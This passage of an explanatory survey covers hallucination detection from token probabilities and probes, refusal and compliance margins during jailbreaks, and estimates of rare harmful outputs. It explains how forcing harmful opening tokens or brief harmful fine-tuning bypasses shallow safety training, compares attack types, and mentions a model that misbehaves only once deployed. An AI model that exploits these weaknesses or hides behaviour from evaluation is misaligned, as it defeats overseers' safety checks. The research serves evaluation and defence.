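A large value of the score suggests a hallucination. The essay *What does a language model model?* questions the score's derivation, which treats a logit as a measure of how likely the whole text is, although the training loss constrains only next-token probabilities. The essay suggests that the score might instead work because training drives logits to extremes on familiar text, while they may stay small after a strange token. Whether this holds in general is an open question. Computing the score requires the raw logits, because their size cannot be recovered from the log-probabilities that a commercial service returns.

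### "Paris" and "It's Paris"

Whole answers can have the same problem as "big" and "huge". A model that puts nearly all its probability on the correct capital of France may still divide it between "Paris" and "It's Paris". The division can change with the prompt. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of a patient assessment where one prompt produces "urgent review" with probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation" with 0.15. Rewording the prompt without changing its information shifts these to 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total probability of the shared meaning stays at 0.60.

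Semantic entropy uses such totals. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and ask a second model, for pairs of answers, whether each implies the other in the context of the question. If the implication holds in both directions, the answers belong to one group. They then add up the probabilities within each group c and calculate the entropy over groups:

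$$P(c) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s), \qquad SE = -\sum_c P(c) \ln P(c)$$

In a simplified version for services that return no token probabilities, P(c) is just the share of samples in the group. Applied to two invented questions, it gives:

| | Capital of France | Composer's birth year |
|---|---|---|
| Four samples | "Paris" | "1871" |
| Three samples | "It's Paris" | "1872" |
| Two samples | "France's capital is Paris" | "1869" |
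| One sample | "Lyon" | "1880" |
| Entropy over wordings (nats) | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Semantic entropy (nats) | 0.33 | 1.28 |

The entropy over wordings cannot separate a model whose answers nearly all mean Paris from one that is guessing. Semantic entropy can, because it puts nine of the ten capital-city answers in one group. But the grouping can fail. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

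Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's final activations. Villani and colleagues, whose tests include newer models, did not find as clear an advantage. In their tests, semantic entropy did worse than perplexity on all eight datasets for GPT-4o-mini and on five of eight for Llama-3-8B. Post-training may be part of the reason. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.97, ten samples all agree about three times in four. When they do, semantic entropy is zero, though token probabilities can still distinguish 0.97 from 0.999.

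Grouping also does not solve the calibration problem. As Dixon points out, a total probability of 0.60 for language that means "urgent" is not a 0.60 chance that the patient's condition is urgent. Converting one to the other requires comparing such totals with known outcomes and then testing the conversion on new cases.

### Confident errors

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* studies wrong answers that a model gives with high certainty about both wording and meaning, even though it can answer the question correctly. The researchers first keep only the questions that a model answers correctly in all six attempts, one using the most likely token at every step and five using some randomness. They then ask the same question in one of two new settings. In the first, a child asks for help with a school project. In the second, a student named Bob takes a test that he only needs to pass, and the prompt contains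 deliberate spelling mistakes. If the model now answers wrongly, they measure its certainty using the probability of the first answer token, the difference between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy.

Even with each measure's threshold set to best separate wrong answers from right ones, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classed as certain. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, made this worse. About 20% of the pretrained Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, and after instruction tuning about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. The same questions also tended to produce confident errors in both settings. For Mistral on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, 28% of the questions with a confident error in at least one setting had one in both, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size.

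These percentages cover only errors on questions the model can answer, in prompts the researchers designed to provoke them, so they don't measure how common confident errors are in ordinary use. In the test setting, the model may also answer wrongly because it is imitating Bob, whom the prompt describes as the less able student. The school-project setting has no such character, so its confident errors are better evidence. A later version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* describes the change of prompt as a seemingly trivial one that could happen in real use.

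A model can also give a wrong answer without being certain of it. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* adds up the probabilities of tokens that express the same answer and measures the correct answer's share when the model commits to an answer. In instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, the correct answer had substantial probability in 16% to 47% of hallucinations, and this percentage rose with model size. These cases are easier to spot from token probabilities than those where the wrong answer has a probability of 0.98 and the list of alternatives gives no useful warning. If the wrong answer has 0.55 and the right one 0.35, the entropy is well above zero and the right answer is on the list.

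*HACK* separately evaluates methods for reducing hallucinations on confident errors that a model makes despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. It finds that some methods that do well overall fail disproportionately on these errors. The published version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* adds a probe-based method and reports that it outperforms existing methods on them. This suggests that the model's activations contain information about these errors that its output probabilities lack.

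### Probes for invented names

The most detailed comparison of the two kinds of evidence comes from Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They asked models for long, detailed answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each name, date, citation or similar item as supported or not. From these labels they trained a linear probe, which turns the activations h_i at token i into a probability that the token belongs to an invented item:

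$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

Here w and b are the trained parameters, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The probe reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model. An item's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be false. A stronger version also trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), small additions to the model's weights, which can slightly change the model's output.

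For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROCs were:

| | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

In long factual answers, entropy catches 30% of the invented items and the linear probe catches 65% when each threshold is set to wrongly flag 10% of the real items. If a fifth of the items were invented, 43% of the entropy flags and 62% of the probe's flags would be correct.

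Entropy detects hallucinations much better in short trivia answers than in long ones, probably because a trivia question asks for one fact, while a long answer also requires the model to choose which fact to mention next. In a biography, a sentence that begins "She also worked with" has many true continuations, so the next token can have high entropy even if every likely name is correct. Farquhar and colleagues had the same problem when they applied semantic entropy to biographies, so they had to break each text into separate claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to those questions.

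The comparison favours the probes because they trained on labels from the same automated process that supplied most of the test labels, while the token-probability scores had no training. A human annotator agreed with that process on 84% of 50 items. In a test with planted errors, the process found 81% of them but wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged items. It also counted items with insufficient evidence as invented, so a probe could score better by flagging obscure names whether or not they were real. On mathematics, which has no names to check and was absent from the probes' training, the linear probe's lead over semantic entropy shrank to 0.07. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the two were level on mathematics, and plain entropy beat the linear probe on trivia, 0.94 to 0.92. The probes' advantage is real, but its size in long answers partly reflects the labels and the choice of task. A detector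 trained on token probabilities with the same labels would have been a fairer baseline.

A probe trained on one model could also detect hallucinations in another model's text, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The probe had no access to the second model's uncertainty when it wrote the text, so the probe must have relied largely on the text itself and on information about it in the first model's activations. When a commercial service withholds probabilities, auditors can therefore run its answers through an open-weight model and apply a probe there.

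Even so, Obeso and colleagues don't consider the probes reliable enough for deployment. When they stopped a model from answering whenever the probe's score was high, they could not meaningfully reduce hallucinations without also losing about half of the correct answers. The probes also have trouble detecting false claims about how real things are related, because these claims contain no invented name to flag.

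### Which hallucinations the probabilities reveal

Farquhar and colleagues use the word "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, in one sample and KRAS G12D in the next. Token probabilities work well for detecting these errors, especially in short answers, where most of the probability goes to the candidate answers themselves. They also expose errors in which the correct answer was nearly as probable as the answer given.

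Token probabilities and semantic entropy do not reliably reveal misconceptions learned from training data, systematic mistakes in reasoning, or falsehoods that training rewarded. In a statement published by the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar called confident and systematic failures the most dangerous. Probes may catch some of these failures, but the evidence so far is mainly about invented names and provoked errors.

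The proportion of errors that don't show up as uncertainty is hard to infer from an AUROC. On long factual answers, entropy had an AUROC of 0.71 but caught only 30% of invented items at a 10% false-alarm rate. If 42% of the invented items stood out perfectly and the other 58% looked exactly like real ones, the AUROC would be the same (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.71), but entropy would catch about 48% of them. Wrong labels may explain some of that shortfall. The rest arises because uncertainty about invented names overlaps with ordinary uncertainty about what to write next, so many errors that raise the entropy still don't stand out. Post-training can also move errors from low confidence to near certainty, so a threshold that worked on one version of a model needs to be tested again on the next.

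## Can refusal and compliance probabilities show how a safety failure unfolds?

Hallucination detectors have to work without information about which tokens the model should have preferred. Researchers have a better idea of what to look for in safety failures, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests usually does so in a few stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Researchers can therefore compare the scores of refusal words with those of compliance words, such as "Sure", at every token. When a model gives a harmful answer, this comparison might show whether a refusal was ever likely and when it stopped being likely.

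### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues compared aligned models, which have had safety training, with base models, which have had only pretraining. They gave both the same 330 harmful requests together with harmful answers, which a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safeguards had written. They then measured the KL divergence at each token k:

$$D_k = D_{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\bigr)$$

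Here x is the request and y_{<k} is the answer before token k. For both Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer has begun, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

The probability of a harmful answer h shows why this is a weakness:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\,P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

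Suppose safety training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001, but leaves the probability of completing the answer after that token at 0.9. The harmful answer becomes 500 times less likely, but an attacker who can force the first token will still get the full answer 90% of the time. Even without an attack, the sampler will draw that token about once in a thousand responses.

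Chat models differ from base models in tone and format as well as in safety, so the divergence alone doesn't show that the early difference concerns refusal. Two further experiments support the view that it does. When the researchers started the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. These models had no safety training, but they had learned in pretraining that text which begins as a refusal usually continues as one. The researchers also started the answers of the aligned model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, with harmful text. It then gave harmful answers to 42.1% of requests after five tokens of that text and 57.0% after 40.

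Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to how models are trained. People who write example answers rarely begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it is rarely penalised for how it would continue one. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on examples that switch to a refusal after up to 100 tokens of harmful text. This increased the divergence at later tokens, and attack success after 40 harmful tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%.

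Some newer methods also produce changes further into the response. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports that their divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts but is low on general ones. The divergence at position k is averaged only over responses of at least k tokens, so the averages at later positions describe only long responses.

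*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request before it decides how to respond. The divergence between the safety-trained version and an unaligned version spreads over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades. Both versions differ sharply from the base model at the first token, because they begin with an assessment and the base model begins with an answer. A comparison with the base model would therefore have picked up this change of format. A monitor limited to the first five tokens would have missed the decision.

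### Which tokens change

The KL divergence shows where two models differ but not which tokens are responsible. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, score each token v by the average difference in its probability between the two models:

$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\bigl[\,p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\bigr]$$

The average is taken over harmful questions x and over positions t in the aligned model's own safe responses. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ten highest-scoring tokens were "I", "'m", the comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Only "cannot" expresses a refusal by itself. The formula gives common tokens higher scores because it subtracts probabilities instead of taking their log-ratio. A token that rises from 0.40 to 0.60 at a given position contributes 0.20, while one that rises from 0.0001 to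 0.01 contributes only 0.0099, even though it has become 100 times as likely.

To test whether these tokens affect safety, the researchers added 5 to the logits of the top 50 at every step of the base model's answers. Attack success fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, compared with 35.0% when they boosted random tokens instead. Equally common tokens would have been a better control, because most random tokens are rare and boosting them barely changes the text. Adding 5 to a logit multiplies the token's odds by about 148, which raises a probability of 0.05 to 0.89 but raises one in a million only to about one in 7,000. Boosting common tokens such as "I" and the comma at every step may produce text too garbled to be harmful. Blocking the 50 tokens completely raised attack success only to 41.5%, so most of the answers that had been harmless stayed harmless without them.

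Fine-tuning can quickly undo safety training, and the change is visible in token probabilities as it happens. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, attack success rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six training steps. The distribution changed most at the first few tokens. Wang and colleagues found that the average probability of their safety tokens fell as the model became less safe.

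Both groups then tried to prevent the damage by keeping probabilities close to those of the aligned model. Qi and colleagues put the strongest constraint on the first five tokens and reduced attack success after harmful fine-tuning from 88.9% to 4.6%. Wang and colleagues tested the same method with other models and training settings. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had trained on mathematics problems mixed with harmful data, attack success was 80.0% with that method and 29.5% with their own, which constrains the safety tokens.

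The safety tokens account for only part of that improvement. In a test on news classification, constraining the whole vocabulary gave an attack success rate of 73.0%. Constraining only the 50 safety tokens gave 69.0%, and weighting them by d(v) gave 51.5%. The rate fell most, to 10.5%, when the researchers also mixed in probabilities that the aligned model had computed without the harmful prompt in its input.

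### The refusal margin over time

Park and colleagues' Temporal Logit Observability follows refusal and compliance through a single response and needs no base model for comparison. It starts from two fixed lists, one with 26 refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and "Sorry", and one with 21 compliance phrases such as "Sure" and "Here's". The method splits the phrases into tokens, averages the ten highest logits from each list, and subtracts one average from the other:

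$$S_t = \mu_{\text{compliance}}(t) - \mu_{\text{refusal}}(t)$$

A positive refusal margin S_t means that compliance words score higher at step t. The method derives three readings from it. S_0 is the margin after the model has read the prompt but before it has produced anything. The average over the T generated tokens is

$$\bar{S} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t$$

The crossing step is the first one at which refusal dominates:

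$$t_{\text{cross}} = \min\{t \ge 1 : S_t < 0\}$$

Park and colleagues call it a sign reversal when a response starts with a positive S_0 but has a negative average. Sign reversals occurred in 40.0% of failed attacks and 7.7% of successful ones.

Raw margins are not comparable across models. Before generation, the average margin on harmful prompts was 1.45 for Llama under one type of attack and 11.97 for Qwen under the same type. Park and colleagues therefore calibrate each reading M against two references, the average over all harmful prompts and the average over harmless prompts in the same attack format:

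$$RP(M) = \frac{M_{\text{success}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}{M_{\text{benign}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}$$

A value of 0 means that successful attacks score the same as the average harmful prompt, and 1 means they score the same as the average harmless one. For example, Llama's S_0 under fictional-scenario attacks averaged 4.43 on harmful prompts and 6.50 on harmless ones. The published value of 0.35 implies an average of about 5.15 for successful attacks, since (5.15 − 4.43)/(6.50 − 4.43) = 0.35. The value for the average margin during generation was 0.84. So successful attacks were about a third of the way from harmful to harmless prompts before the first token, and most of the way during the answer.

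The tests covered four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma) and three types of attack (multi-turn conversations, optimised suffixes and fictional scenarios). Each of the 12 combinations of model and attack used 60 harmful prompts. Another model, Llama Guard, classified each attack as successful or unsuccessful.

The main result is that conditions with nearly equal success rates can have different calibrated values. Fictional scenarios succeeded 55.0% of the time against Llama and 58.3% against Qwen, but the two conditions were 0.57 apart (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.03) on a plot of calibrated S_0 against calibrated average margin. Sampling noise alone would also produce a positive distance, since distances can't be negative, and the researchers did not test how large it would be. Qwen's calibrated values for fictional scenarios were not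 reliably different from zero.

The distance between Llama under fictional scenarios (55.0% success rate) and Mistral under optimised suffixes (56.7%) is larger, at 1.01. But about a third of it arises because the formula's denominator was negative for Mistral, whose average margin was lower on harmless prompts than on harmful ones. In both conditions, successful attacks had a higher margin than the average harmful prompt, by about 0.70 for Llama and 0.12 for Mistral. Calibration turned these differences into +0.84 and −0.17, so two changes in the same direction appear opposite. If Mistral's value were +0.17, the two conditions would be about 0.67 apart.

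The calibrated values also shrink as attacks become more successful, because the harmful average includes the successes:

$$M_{\text{success}} - M_{\text{harmful}} = (1 - \text{ASR})(M_{\text{success}} - M_{\text{failed}})$$

When the attack success rate (ASR) is 80%, the numerator is only a fifth of the actual gap between successful and failed attacks. Park and colleagues present this as deliberate, with the success rate serving as the main source of information when attacks usually work. As a result, though, the method reveals least about how a model fails when attacks succeed most often.

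### Predicting the outcome from early tokens

The margin can also predict whether an individual attack will succeed. The table gives AUROCs for all 720 harmful prompts together and for the average of the 12 conditions taken separately:

| Reading | All prompts together | Average of separate conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before generation | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| Average margin over the first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
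| First step at which refusal dominates | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Average margin over the whole response | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| Refusal keywords | 0.748 | 0.702 |

The first column overstates how well the readings distinguish successes from failures under the same attack. Success rates ranged from 5% to 80%, so many of the pairs used to calculate the AUROC compare a success from an effective attack with a failure from an ineffective one. Based on the published counts, a detector that ignored the response and ranked each prompt by the success rate of its model and attack would have an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.784 for the crossing step.

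In the second column, which avoids this problem, the keyword baseline does better than the crossing step. The margin over the first five tokens does slightly better than the keywords and is available almost immediately. Individual results also differ widely from the averages. For Qwen under optimised suffixes, every reading was close to guessing (AUROC 0.51 to 0.55). For Llama under the same attack type, the crossing step had an AUROC of 0.987, but only five attacks succeeded.

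The success labels add some uncertainty. People checked 240 responses, chosen to include many that automatic judges disagreed about, and labelled 108 ambiguous. Llama Guard agreed with the human label on 102 of the other 132. With other judges, the AUROC of the first five tokens was 0.752 or 0.820, depending on the judge.

Plain entropy may contain much of the same information as the average margin. On 60 harmful prompts for Llama, entropy had an AUROC of 0.898, compared with 0.932 for the margin. Few of those attacks succeeded, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The margin is easier to interpret, because high entropy alone does not show which kinds of response the probability is spread across.

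### Agreement with the model's activations

If the margin reflects how the model handles a harmful request, it should correlate with the model's activations. Park and colleagues took activations from a layer halfway through each model and subtracted the average on harmless prompts from the average on harmful prompts. They treated the result as a refusal direction and measured how far the activations pointed along it while the model wrote its response. This measurement should correlate negatively with the compliance margin.

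The correlation was negative in 10 of the 12 conditions. For Llama, the correlations were strong, between −0.70 and −0.79. For Mistral, they were only −0.14 and −0.17 in two of the three conditions, so correlations can agree in sign even when some are very weak. Both exceptions were for Qwen, whose average correlation was about zero.

Qwen's activations contain information that the word lists miss. Over the whole response, the refusal direction predicted success on Qwen with an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.551 for the margin. Across all four models, the refusal direction averaged 0.826 and the margin 0.744. These results are correlations, and the researchers did not test for causes with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another.

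### Stopping a response early

Park and colleagues turned the crossing step into a rule that stops the model and substitutes a standard refusal if refusal has not dominated at any of the first five tokens. The rule cut the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. The average success rate fell from 50.8% to 11.0% for optimised suffixes and fictional scenarios, but stayed at 17.1% for multi-turn attacks, the third type tested.

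The rule stops every response whose margin stays at or above zero for five tokens, yet it never stopped a response to an ordinary harmless request. Refusal words must therefore have outscored compliance words at least once near the start of every ordinary helpful answer. The same must have happened in all 41 successful multi-turn attacks, since the rule stopped none of them. A brief dip below zero is evidently normal in many answers and need not mean that the model came close to refusing.

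The word lists may explain these dips. The method breaks phrases into tokens and ignores their order, so "Step 1" contributes the digit 1 wherever a digit is likely, and other phrases contribute common word fragments. The choice of words also affects whether the margin is above or below zero. In a test on Llama, adding compliance phrases moved the average margin from −1.44 to +0.52 but hardly changed the AUROC, which went from 0.971 to 0.964. But the stopping rule compares the margin with zero, so this change could make it behave quite differently.

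The rule stopped 46.0% of harmless requests written in an attack format. To reduce these false alarms, the researchers tried stopping a response only if S_0 had also been below 6.3. False alarms fell to 12.6%, but the reduction in attack success shrank from 26.5 to 17.1 percentage points. The single threshold suited some models much better than others. Qwen's average S_0 on harmless prompts was above 12, so its false alarms disappeared. Mistral's average was between 3.10 and 5.25, depending on the attack format, and 44.4% of its harmless prompts still triggered the rule. The stopping rule uses raw margins, without the calibration that was meant to correct for these differences in scale.

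### Better word lists, and access to them

A fixed list of phrases works only if the model uses those phrases. Park and colleagues also derived lists from the words that distinguished successful attacks from other responses. These lists were much better at classifying finished responses to the attacks they came from. However, they mostly contained topic words such as "phishing" and "rootkit", and when the researchers applied them to other attacks or models, the average AUROC fell from about 0.93 to about 0.65.

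*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) chooses tokens by comparing requests instead of responses. It averages each token's probability of being the first token of an answer, once over harmful requests and once over harmless ones, and keeps the 500 tokens whose two averages differ most. It classifies a new request as harmful if the probabilities of these tokens are close enough to those for known harmful requests.

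Many of the 500 tokens have no obvious connection with refusal. Lee and colleagues report that refusal tokens vary considerably between models and capture only a small part of the available signal, whereas the 500 tokens, chosen on one Llama model, also work on models from other families. Across five kinds of attack and six models, their filter consistently had the lowest or nearly the lowest rate of harmful compliance among the defences they compared. However, it classifies requests before the answer begins, so it can identify a dangerous request but can't show how the response develops.

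Both methods need far more than a standard list of alternatives. Park and colleagues simulated a top-20 list for Llama and found that it contained only 2% to 3% of the refusal tokens and 1.5% to 2.6% of the compliance tokens. Margins calculated from that list were useless because their correlations with the true margins were between −0.12 and −0.01. Even with the top 200 tokens, the correlation under optimised suffixes was only 0.04. For now, only people who can run the model themselves can use the refusal margin.

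### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before the answer, so they rarely open with a stock refusal. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled many responses to harmful requests from two such models and found that most began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. Looking only for refusal words at the first token would therefore make these responses look compliant, whether or not the model later refused.

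Yang and colleagues therefore looked at activations instead of token probabilities. They took three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and paired each with an ordinary chat model from the same family. They extracted directions associated with refusal from the chat models and measured how strongly both models' activations aligned with them. While the models read a harmful prompt, alignment was fairly similar within each pair. At the first generated token, it stayed high in the chat model but dropped sharply in the reasoning model. They call this drop onset refusal collapse.

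To measure the collapse, they took the increase in the gap between the two models from the last prompt token to the first generated one, and divided it by the average size of the four readings involved. This measure cannot exceed 400%. The results varied widely, with 189% for the Llama pair, 100% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair and 20% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair.

The two models in a pair usually generate different first tokens, which complicates the comparison. Activations at "Okay" may point away from refusal simply because of the word. Giving both models the same first token would separate this effect from a real loss of refusal.

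Yang and colleagues tested whether the start of a model's reasoning affects attack success. Forcing the reasoning to begin with one safety-related token, such as "Safety", cut attack success from 37.4% to 4.5% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding the refusal direction to the activations at the first token had a similar effect. They also trained an artificial token to make the model safer. Attack success on the Llama model was 2.2% with this token at the end of the prompt and 41.9% with it at the beginning.

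These interventions show that a small change at the start can redirect the whole response. They are weaker evidence that the collapse causes ordinary failures, because a push towards refusal might make a model safer even if no collapse had occurred. Increased refusals of harmless requests suggest such a general effect. A longer safety phrase at the start of the Llama model's reasoning raised its score for refusing harmless requests from 5.2% to 22.4%. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found the same trade-off with a similar phrase in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, compliance with harmful requests fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 21.2% to 49.1%.

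Ri and colleagues also asked how early the outcome can be predicted. They trained a probe on the last-layer activations of four open-weight models at the first token of the reasoning. The probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, whether the final answer would be a refusal. The signal appeared near the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

Later reasoning rarely changed the outcome. The researchers cut the reasoning off at different points and sampled eight final answers from each. They measured how unsettled the outcome still was with 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals among the eight answers. This value is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, and a split of 95 to 5 would give 0.19. Between 15% and 34% of reasoning texts switched at least once between leaning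 towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the answer.

An early prediction and an early loss of refusal are compatible, because the refusal reading can drop for reasoning models in general and still be higher for requests they will refuse than for those they will answer. The two results suggest that tracking refusal words through a long chain of thought would often record changes in the text after the outcome was settled.

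The first-token probabilities of reasoning models can be informative even if nearly every response begins with the same token. Ri and colleagues compared their probe with a classifier given only the token the model produced. This classifier performed close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.60, as expected if nearly every response begins with "Okay". The full distribution contains much more information. A model computes its logits by rescaling the last layer's activations and applying a fixed linear calculation, so the complete list of logits retains nearly all the information that the probe used. Lee and colleagues' 500 chosen tokens show that some of this information can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. These studies have not tested whether it can also predict which harmful requests a reasoning model will answer, but doing so would take little extra work because the logits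 can be calculated from the activations that Ri and colleagues collected.

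## Can probabilities reveal behaviour too rare to appear in samples?

The refusal margin describes a response that the model is already writing. Some failures may never appear in a test at all, because the model produces them only once in a million responses. If each response fails with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n responses is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For p = 10⁻⁶ and n = 10,000, the chance of seeing even one failure is about 1%. Finding no failures in n responses shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which here is 3 in 10,000, or 300 times the true rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a failure rate of one in a million and a million queries a day would produce about one harmful output a day.

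### Calculating a probability instead of counting failures

A model doesn't have to produce a text for researchers to learn the text's probability. They can supply the text themselves and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a customer-service model begins its answer with "I" with probability 0.20, follows that with "hate" with probability 0.00001, and follows that with "you" with probability 0.50:

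$$0.20 \times 0.00001 \times 0.50 = 10^{-6}$$

A single run of the model over the prompt and these three tokens gives all three probabilities. Sampling would take about a million responses, on average, to produce the phrase once.

The calculation covers only one wording, though. The model could also write "I really hate you" or "I can't stand you", and 100,000 wordings with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each would add up to one in 10,000. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of 20 tokens, so nobody can check them all and add up the probabilities of the hostile ones.

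A partial sum is still useful because it can never exceed the true probability, so it gives a lower bound even if it leaves out many harmful responses. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful responses token by token and add up their probabilities. The search favours beginnings that are fairly likely and whose activations resemble those of known harmful responses. When a separate test classifies a beginning as harmful, they add its whole probability to the total and stop exploring it, on the assumption that nothing written later can make the response harmless.

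When Llama-3.2-3B was asked for the ingredients of a bomb, the search found a lower bound of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of failure after generating 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no failures and gave an upper limit of 0.052. The true probability could be anywhere between these two bounds, which differ by a factor of 120,000. The comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage, since its upper limit implies only about 69 responses. For Phi-4 and a similar request, the lower bound was 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴, which proves that the failure is possible but is too small to matter in practice.

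A response counted as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names, so a warning that mentioned one would also count. The bounds apply only to the chosen temperature and filter. At a temperature of 0.2, the Llama bound fell to 3.76 × 10⁻¹⁹. But the search also returns the responses themselves. In one experiment it found an odd token, "IAA", that was consistently among the ten most likely candidates and led to harmful answers when chosen.

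### Rare outputs in small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave an early formal treatment of the problem for language models, following earlier work on image classifiers. Their model always chooses the most likely next token, so all the randomness comes from the input. Given a distribution D over inputs x and a target token t, the task is to estimate

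$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) = t]$$

The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. Reference values came from running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. The target tokens were chosen to have probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each estimation method was allowed roughly 65,000 runs of the model. The reference values are rough for the rarest tokens because those tokens appeared only about four times.

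Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution q that makes the rare event common and then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[F] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}_F(x)\right]$$

Here p is the original distribution, F is the rare event, and the last term is 1 when F occurs and 0 otherwise. An input that triggers the event and is 10,000 times as likely under q as under p counts as a ten-thousandth of an event. The simpler method raises each input token's probability separately, according to how much that token tends to increase the target's logit. The other method changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find tokens that have an effect only in combination.

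The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which estimates the probability without finding any input that triggers the event. The first measures the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit, then fits a bell curve to these gaps to estimate how often the target would have the highest logit. The second splits each set of final activations into two parts and combines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The second method works only if the two parts are independent.

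Wu and Hilton report squared errors in the logarithm of the probability. Taking the square root and converting back gives a typical error as a factor:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Bell curve fitted to logit gaps | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
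| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The bell-curve method is the only one that uses output scores alone, and it is barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Even the best method was typically off by a factor of about five on the largest model. These errors would probably be larger in practice, because Wu and Hilton corrected each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other target tokens.

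The researchers remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the event. A model might misbehave only when it sees evidence that its developers have released it. But recombining activations was less accurate than importance sampling even with many more samples, so the independence assumption is a limitation. The experiments also cover only single output tokens and inputs whose tokens are drawn independently, which are much simpler cases than a harmful answer to a real question.

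### Sampling from a less safe model

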